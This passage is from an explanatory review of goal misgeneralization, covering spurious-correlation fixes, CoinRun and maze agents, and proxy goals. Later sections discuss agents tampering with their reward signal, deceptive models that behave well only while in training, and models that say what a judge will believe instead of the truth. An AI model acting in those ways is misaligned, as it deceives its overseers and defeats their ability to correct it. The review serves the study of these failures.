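| Ordinary, until every example fits | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Group-robust, until every example fits | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Group-robust, strong weight penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 74.2% | 86.0% |

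The agents in the grid games probably failed in the second way. They saw new mazes in every round and had nothing to memorize, so a corner-seeking mouse at α = 1% should have been losing reward in the altered training levels too. An agent trained on few levels would fail in a way closer to the first, because it could memorize the altered ones. A designer can tell the two apart by checking performance on the rare training cases separately. If that performance is poor, those cases need more weight. If it is perfect but the test result is poor, more weight may not help.

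### What group-robust training recovers

Reweighting counts each minority example more heavily, in proportion to how rare its group is. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which looks for the network θ with the smallest loss on its worst group g:

min over θ of [ max over g of (average loss of θ on group g) ]

During training, group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. This resembles the game between an agent and a regret-seeking adversary, with groups in place of levels. But group DRO uses loss rather than regret, so a group full of wrongly labelled pictures could take up much of the weight, just as the adversary that minimized return chose unsolvable mazes.

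After tuning all three methods, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points, and its gains in worst-group accuracy required regularization. On CelebA, a group DRO network that fitted every training example had the same worst-group accuracy as an ordinary network, 41.1%, because with no training errors left, there was no worst group to improve. For linear models that can separate all the training examples, training provably converges to the same solution however the examples are weighted.

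Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the designer knows which feature is spurious and can use it to define the groups. They also tested a weaker assumption on CelebA by grouping people by whether they wore lipstick and by four irrelevant attributes, instead of by gender. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. An approximate guess at the spurious feature therefore recovered most of the benefit, but the designer still had to make that guess.

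### Retraining only the last layer

The grey-background results suggested that networks which rely on the background still learn to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues used this in a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Discard the last layer, which combines the features that the rest of the network computes.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

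Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. The small set came from validation data, which in Waterbirds has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, so the method benefits from counterexamples that ordinary training does not use.

The networks had also been trained on a large collection of photographs before Waterbirds, so they may already have been able to recognize birds. The two-halves experiment avoids this problem because its networks were trained from scratch. Even when the digit in the top half had predicted the label perfectly, a new last layer could identify the image in the bottom half if it was a digit or a piece of clothing. It could not do so reliably for a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a 0 or a 1.

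The paper's title claims that retraining the last layer is sufficient, but later work disputes this. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and test, for instance by changing which bird species it contained. Most methods lost worst-group accuracy on that version of Waterbirds, and last-layer retraining degraded substantially on a dataset of coloured digits. Balancing the groups does not help much if the counterexamples cover only some of the ways the correlation can fail. Similarly, moving the cheese a short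 way from the corner left the rest of the maze untested.

### Counterexamples in fine-tuning

The same question arises when developers fine-tune large pretrained models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data with a spurious ratio of either 10% or 90%. This ratio sets how much of the data contains a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task, models trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, averaged 40.1% accuracy at the lower ratio and 37.1% at the higher one. All three models did worse at the higher ratio, by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

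That effect is small for such a large change in the data, and far smaller than the drop in accuracy for the worst group in CelebA. One possible reason is that pretraining had already taught the models most of what the task requires. On another instruction task, models fine-tuned on example answers had accuracy at or near zero at both ratios, so it is impossible to tell from that task whether the ratio mattered.

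*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that take both images and text, an 11-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on datasets in which the share of examples with spurious correlations ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The rest were ordinary questions. The test examples involved different types of correlation from those in training, so the models could not succeed just by learning the ones they had seen. Accuracy on the test examples rose with the share of spurious-correlation examples in training, which means that counterexamples to some shortcuts can help against others. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell. Similarly, the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained only on key-rich levels did worse when they returned to ordinary ones.

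Adding counterexamples can also help less if their labels are unreliable. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied a strong student model trained on the answers of a weaker teacher. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's improvement over the teacher grew with the share of minority examples in the student's training data. When the teacher had learned the spurious correlation, the improvement shrank as that share rose to one half. A biased teacher presumably mislabels many minority examples, and the student learns from those mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rule out the equivalent problem by assuming that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels.

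### Where the parallel breaks down

A classifier's dataset is fixed before training starts. If 5% of the images go against the correlation, they make up 5% of what the network sees, however badly it classifies them. But an agent's policy affects what it experiences, so the share of altered levels can differ from the share of useful experience. In CoinRun, for example, failed runs can last longer than successful ones. In an altered maze, a mouse that has learned to head for the corner may never come near the cheese.

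The mouse has to find the cheese by exploring. When the network misclassifies a waterbird, it learns the correct answer from the label, but a mouse that waits in the corner gets no reward and learns nothing about where the cheese is. At α = 1%, it would come across displaced cheese by accident in only about 0.1% of all its mazes. Displacing the cheese in 1% of mazes may therefore help much less than including 1% minority examples in a set of photographs.

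Reward is also delayed, and a mistake may reduce it only slightly. A classifier that follows the background gets a minority image completely wrong, whereas a mouse that visits the corner before going to nearby cheese loses only a little reward to discounting over the extra steps. Two sets of counterexamples that make up the same share of the training data can therefore exert very different pressure on an agent, which is much less of a concern when every error counts the same.

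In other respects, the agent's task is easier. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a kind of linear regression, that reducing a model's reliance on a spurious feature can increase its test error on data like the training data. When a bird is blurred, for example, the background can help identify it. In a fully visible maze, the mouse can see the cheese, so the corner's position adds no information, and a policy that seeks the cheese never has to give up reward in ordinary levels. This would change if the mouse could see only part of the maze, because the corner would then be a sensible place to look first.

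Competent pursuit of the wrong goal has no exact equivalent in a classifier. An agent that avoids obstacles and runs to the corner shows its skill over many steps, and Langosco and colleagues can compare its path with that of a rule-based policy. A classifier produces only one label per input. An error rate well above 50% on a two-way choice is some evidence that it is competently using the wrong feature rather than guessing. The ordinary CelebA network misclassified nearly 59% of its worst group, but a bias toward the more common label could produce the same figure.

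Last-layer retraining comes closer to the test Shah and colleagues require, in which a little further tuning must be enough to make a system achieve the intended goal. When a new last layer raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points, the network already had most of the ability it needed. To run the same experiment on a corner-seeking mouse, researchers would replace the final layer of its policy, train the new layer on a few mazes with the cheese in varied places, and record whether the mouse can reach the cheese.

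## Proxy goals that training diversity cannot separate from the intended goal

A designer can retrain a corner-seeking mouse on varied mazes because such mazes are easy to build and the reward in them is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume both conditions, but one of them fails for some proxy goals. In those cases, either the designer cannot build training levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, or the only such levels the designer can build reward the wrong behaviour.

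| Obstacle | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the level | Keep the plant safe | Keep the gauges in their normal range | Argued, with a demonstrated analogue in a game |
| The judge gives the wrong reward in the level | Tell the truth | Say what the judge will believe | Argued, with some experimental support |
| The proxy refers to training | Get the cheese | Get the cheese while in training | Argued |
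| The goals agree in every possible level | Get the cheese, worth 1 | Get the cheese, worth 2 | Follows from the definitions |

### Levels that nobody can build

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant learns to keep the pressure gauges in their normal range. This goal leads to the same actions as keeping the plant safe, except when a gauge fails during a leak, and developers won't cause a leak to train the agent.

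The time needed to collect varied training data can limit its diversity, just as danger can. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained by domain randomization needed about 10% of their training mazes to be altered, or roughly 160,000 mazes. If a real robot took one minute per maze, the altered mazes alone would take nearly four months without a break.

The situation that separates a proxy from the intended goal may also arise later than anything in training. Shah and colleagues demonstrated a mild form of this with a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields, and a monster that attacks a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a stage without monsters. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when only apples were worth anything. A game designer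 can lengthen the training episodes, but nobody can train an agent today on conditions that will first arise in ten years.

The main proposal for separating a proxy goal from the intended goal is simulation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that designers can already use simulators and models that generate environments to train agents in a very wide range of situations. They also expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. But the simulator must be able to represent whatever separates the two goals. For example, if its pressure gauges are always accurate, no adversary can find a level in which a gauge fails, and the minimax regret guarantee does not cover such a level.

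An agent might still learn the intended goal if its inductive biases favour it, even when no training level separates that goal from the proxy. Langosco and colleagues consider the preconditions for goal misgeneralization so weak that the outcome depends mostly on these biases. Existing experiments give little reason to rely on them. CoinRun agents pursued the proxy consistently across seeds, and in the yellow-line maze, whether some agents followed colour or shape depended only on the random seed.

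### Judges who reward the wrong answer

Sometimes the designer can build a level where the proxy and the intended goal differ, but the judge who gives the reward makes mistakes in that level. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look fine whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain the information that the cameras will be wrong, and the problem is to train it to report this.

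One way to train a model to tell the truth is to ask it questions and reward the answers that a person judges to be true. Two goals fit this training: "tell the truth" and "say what the person will believe". The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains why careful labelling does not separate them. If the person makes no mistakes, both goals earn full reward, and if the person does make mistakes, the second goal earns more.

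Suppose a designer has 1,000 yes-or-no training questions. A judge's quick answers are right on 960 and wrong on 40. A slow, careful check corrects 30 of the 40 errors and leaves the other 10.

| What the model does | Answers that match the final labels |
|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 990 |
| Says what the judge believed at first | 970 |
| Says what the judge believes after the check | 1,000 |

The 30 corrected questions act as distinguishing levels because they penalize a model that repeats the judge's first impression, but they cannot penalize a model that predicts the final label. Adding more hard questions puts the truthful model further behind the label-predicting model whenever some of them fool the careful check, because the truthful model loses a point on each of those. If the designer finds and removes the 10 wrong labels, the two models only tie.

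The feedback experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that mistaken judges can reward persuasion, but it does not show that a model trained with perfect labels would learn to please the judge.

Training might still favour a truthful model over one that says what a person will believe, because the second has to predict the person's mistakes as well as the facts, which would make it more complex. But a capable model may already predict people well for other reasons, and truthful answers may also be hard to produce. The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the two are organized very differently, that mapping could be more complex than predicting what people will say.

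The Center later offered prizes for training methods that would solve the problem. According to *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches the Center had already considered.

Wrong rewards also blur the line between goal misgeneralization and misspecification. Suppose a language model answers a question that its designers wanted it to decline. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, this is goal misgeneralization if the people who labelled the training data would have preferred a polite refusal. Otherwise, the model has exploited a faulty specification. The post predicts that such judgements will become harder as systems grow more complicated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that, in the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal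 from a proxy, future methods could treat the goal as underspecified and encourage safe behaviour instead of trusting the reward.

### The outcome and the reward signal

A more general version of the problem concerns the reward itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies its designers. The agent has to work out what satisfied them and may conclude that it was the sending of the reward. Cohen et al. argue that no observation can refute that conclusion.

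The mouse shows why. Suppose it can reach the cheese or tamper with the device that delivers its reward.

| What happens | Reward received | Does "cheese earns reward" fit? | Does "the reward signal is the goal" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse reaches the cheese | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The mouse tampers, and the designer does not notice | 1 | No | Yes |
| The mouse tampers, and the designer withholds the reward | 0 | Yes | Yes |

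The designer can correct the mouse only by changing the reward it receives, and no such change can rule out that the mouse's goal is the reward itself. Catching the mouse tampering discourages the kinds the designer can detect, but undetected tampering earns full reward, so a level in which it is possible favours the wrong goal.

Cohen and colleagues argue from a few assumptions that an advanced agent with a learned goal, planning in an unknown environment, could have an incentive to intervene in how its reward arrives. They discuss several remedies and their concerns about each: making the agent care only about the near future, training it to imitate people, having it choose among fairly good actions instead of the best one, making it averse to risk, and inferring the reward function from human behaviour.

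Alex Turner has argued that agents may not learn reward as a goal. Reward changes a network by strengthening the behaviour that came before it. If a mouse has earned reward only by eating cheese, training has strengthened its cheese-seeking but not reward tampering, which it has never tried. On this view, a network's behaviour in training can fit the description "maximize the reward signal" even if the network has not learned to pursue that goal.

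The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues provides some evidence for Turner's side. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it had the information to notice that its partner was leading it astray, but it kept following. An agent pursuing the reward signal would have stopped.

This does not refute Cohen and colleagues' argument, which is about agents that form hypotheses about their goal and plan around them. The two positions differ on whether training produces that kind of agent. If it does, the agent could consider tampering without ever having tried it, so the lack of past reward for tampering would offer little protection.

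### Proxies that refer to training

The proxy goal can also mention training itself. Let R be the intended reward function, R″ some other one, and T a variable that is 1 during training and 0 afterwards. The proxy is

R′ = R if T = 1, and R″ if T = 0

An agent with this goal has zero regret in every training level. Any distinguishing level the designer adds becomes a training level, where T is 1, so the agent behaves well there too. An adversary that searches for high regret finds none, because it measures regret during training.

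However, an agent can act on T only if something in its input reveals it. The grid-game mouse sees only walls, cheese and its own position, which don't differ between training and deployment, so it will behave the same way in both. A designer can therefore weaken this proxy by removing clues, for example by varying dates or making training tasks resemble real use. Some clues are hard to fake, such as a news story from after the end of training, and nobody can build training levels that contain them.

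An agent trained from scratch also has little reason to learn such a clue. T never changes during training, so attending to it earns no extra reward. This reply is weaker for language models, which may have learned during pretraining how developers train and test AI systems.

Some systems might not need a learned rule about training. DeepMind (2022) compares two hypothetical advanced systems, an intended model that does what its designers want and a deceptive model that has some undesired goal but is assumed to be smart enough to know it will be penalized for acting against their intentions. Both behave identically in training. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues also warn that systems with misaligned goals may deceive their operators to reach those goals.

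One reason to take the deceptive model seriously is that many different goals, only one of them intended, would lead to the same strategy. Whether a system's goal is cheese, keys or something stranger, behaving well in training serves that goal if bad behaviour would be penalised. Friedl and colleagues' theorem likewise allows for the wrong goal if training does not favour one equally capable agent over another.

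However, training may favour a system that pursues the intended goal directly. Such a system does not need to reason about penalties, so it may be simpler and easier for training to find. A deceptive system must have an undesired goal, understand that it is in training and plan around the penalty, all before training has corrected the goal. Varied levels may help if they come early, while the system still acts openly on the undesired goal. Once a system behaves well for strategic reasons, its behaviour no longer reveals the goal that needs correcting.

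### Goals that agree everywhere

In the remaining case, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals in every possible level, as when the goals differ only in the size of the reward for the cheese. A policy that is optimal for the proxy then always has zero regret, so the two can be treated as the same goal.

This reasoning holds only for policies that are exactly optimal. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, while the proxy gives 1 for the left and 0.99 for the right. The left door is the best choice under both goals. But an agent that has learned the proxy imperfectly might choose the right door, which loses only 0.01 of reward under the proxy but the full 1 under the intended goal.

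A designer also has to establish that the goals agree in every possible level, not just those anyone has thought of. Retraining can also expose a difference between the goals. Brown and Young's agents carried attractions from one stage of training into the next, so two agents that behave alike now may respond differently to new training.

### Asking an expert

If the designer cannot supply training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the agent could ask for help when it meets such a level in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this alternative. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested it in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. When the first agent asked for help, it took the expert's action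 for that step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often agents got the coin when they asked for help on the same share of steps.

Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to decide when it should ask for help. For example, an agent might ask when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold set from its training record. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and they performed about equally well. But the agents mostly asked at the far wall, after they had missed the coin, and rarely when they reached a coin in the middle of the level. Because an agent that competently pursues a proxy is confident while it does so, its uncertainty is a poor warning that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

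Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which compares each observation with those from training. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty methods when it used the raw image, in which the coin takes up few pixels, but clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation of the image. Yet an agent that asked for help at random moments beat the uncertainty methods by a wide margin and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking works because it spreads help across the whole level, so the expert can intervene before the agent passes the coin.

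To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on the test levels, which a designer normally could not do. At every step, each controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert alone.

| Controller's input | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
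| The raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The second controller asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins were, and did not respond to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. This inference may be too strong, because the controller took input only from the network's second-to-last layer, and the coin still had some influence on the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained without any moved coins. A direct test would be to try to read the coin's position from each layer of the network.

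A successor study extends the idea to more tasks. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, let the agent hand control to an expert and take it back, and charged for the help:

score per step = reward − c × (the expert's average reward per step), with the charge for steps under the expert's control

The value of c ranges from 0 to 1, and an agent that always hands over control scores about zero at c = 1. The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three. Asking at random, with a frequency tuned in advance, was again among the strong methods. Replacing the agents' rules for asking with ones trained on the test tasks improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, so the simple rules were a large part of the problem.

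These results are less informative about goal misgeneralization than the CoinRun experiment. The sample tasks that Danesh and colleagues show change the game difficulty, maze size or block colour, but do not move the goal. They also choose a rule before deployment by simulating the test with a weaker agent trained on few tasks. That agent fails because it lacks skill, so a rule that detects its failures may miss an agent that skilfully goes to the wrong place.

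Whether asking an expert helps also depends on why the goals are hard to separate. An expert can help in situations that were too rare or dangerous to create in training, if there is time to ask. If the expert makes the same mistakes as whoever judged the agent during training, the agent learns nothing new from asking. A deceptive agent that decides when to ask could choose not to.

### Describing the goal in words

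A designer can also describe the task to the agent in natural language. Starace (2023), cited by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, did this to make agents more likely to generalize to the right goal. A reward of 1 for reaching cheese in the corner fits both going to the cheese and going to the corner, but the instruction "go to the cheese" names only the first.

An instruction helps only if the agent has learned what it means. If every training maze comes with the same instruction and has cheese in the corner, the agent can ignore the instruction. If other training mazes come with instructions to find a key or a dish, which can be anywhere, the agent can learn to look for whatever the instruction names. That rule would also lead it to cheese in a new place, even if the cheese was always in the corner during training.

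*QuickLAP* (2025) measured how much language helps in estimating what a person wants from a robot arm. With only the person's physical corrections, which could not show whether the person cared about avoiding an obstacle or reaching the target, the error in the inferred reward was 0.102. Language alone reduced it to 0.043, and using both gave 0.044. However, the language-only version had an advantage because its language model also received a description of the physical corrections.

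Instructions can be ambiguous too. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example of "stay away", which does not specify what to avoid. Its method uses a language model to compare a person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same points. If the demonstration bends away from a table, the model can complete the instruction as "stay away from the table". This works only where the demonstration differs from the shortest path, so it again requires a situation in which the possible meanings lead to different behavior.

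Even clear instructions may not reliably control a trained system. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) varied the wording of an instruction to put an apple in a pan while keeping the apple in the same place. π0.5, the best off-the-shelf robot model in the paper's main evaluation, was sensitive to paraphrases and to instructions with too little or too much detail.

Instructions do least to rule out the goals in the middle of the table at the start of this section. If a model is trained on the instruction "answer truthfully" paired with answers that a judge has graded, it can learn that the phrase means "say what the judge will accept". Similarly, instructing a deceptive system to behave well after training would not change its reasons for obeying.

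### Changing what the agent learns by default

Some methods supply information about the goal from outside the original reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2024 paper, a language model identifies situations in which an agent is likely to fail, and its preferences are used to train a reward model that guides further training. This replaces a missing reward with the language model's judgement, so any mistakes in that judgement carry over. ACE, the algorithm in *CoinRun*, needs both unrewarded levels in which the goals differ and a person to choose between candidate goals. ACCEL at α = 0 needs edits that can create levels that distinguish the goals.

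Removing the proxy's feature from the input does not require training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse whose input left out the dish grid could not see the dish, so it would have only the cheese to guide it in both ordinary and altered levels. The same approach would mean hiding from a system the clues that reveal whether it is in training. This does not work when the task depends on the feature. The mouse in Cheese in the Corner needs to see the outer walls to find its way, so it can always see where the corner is.
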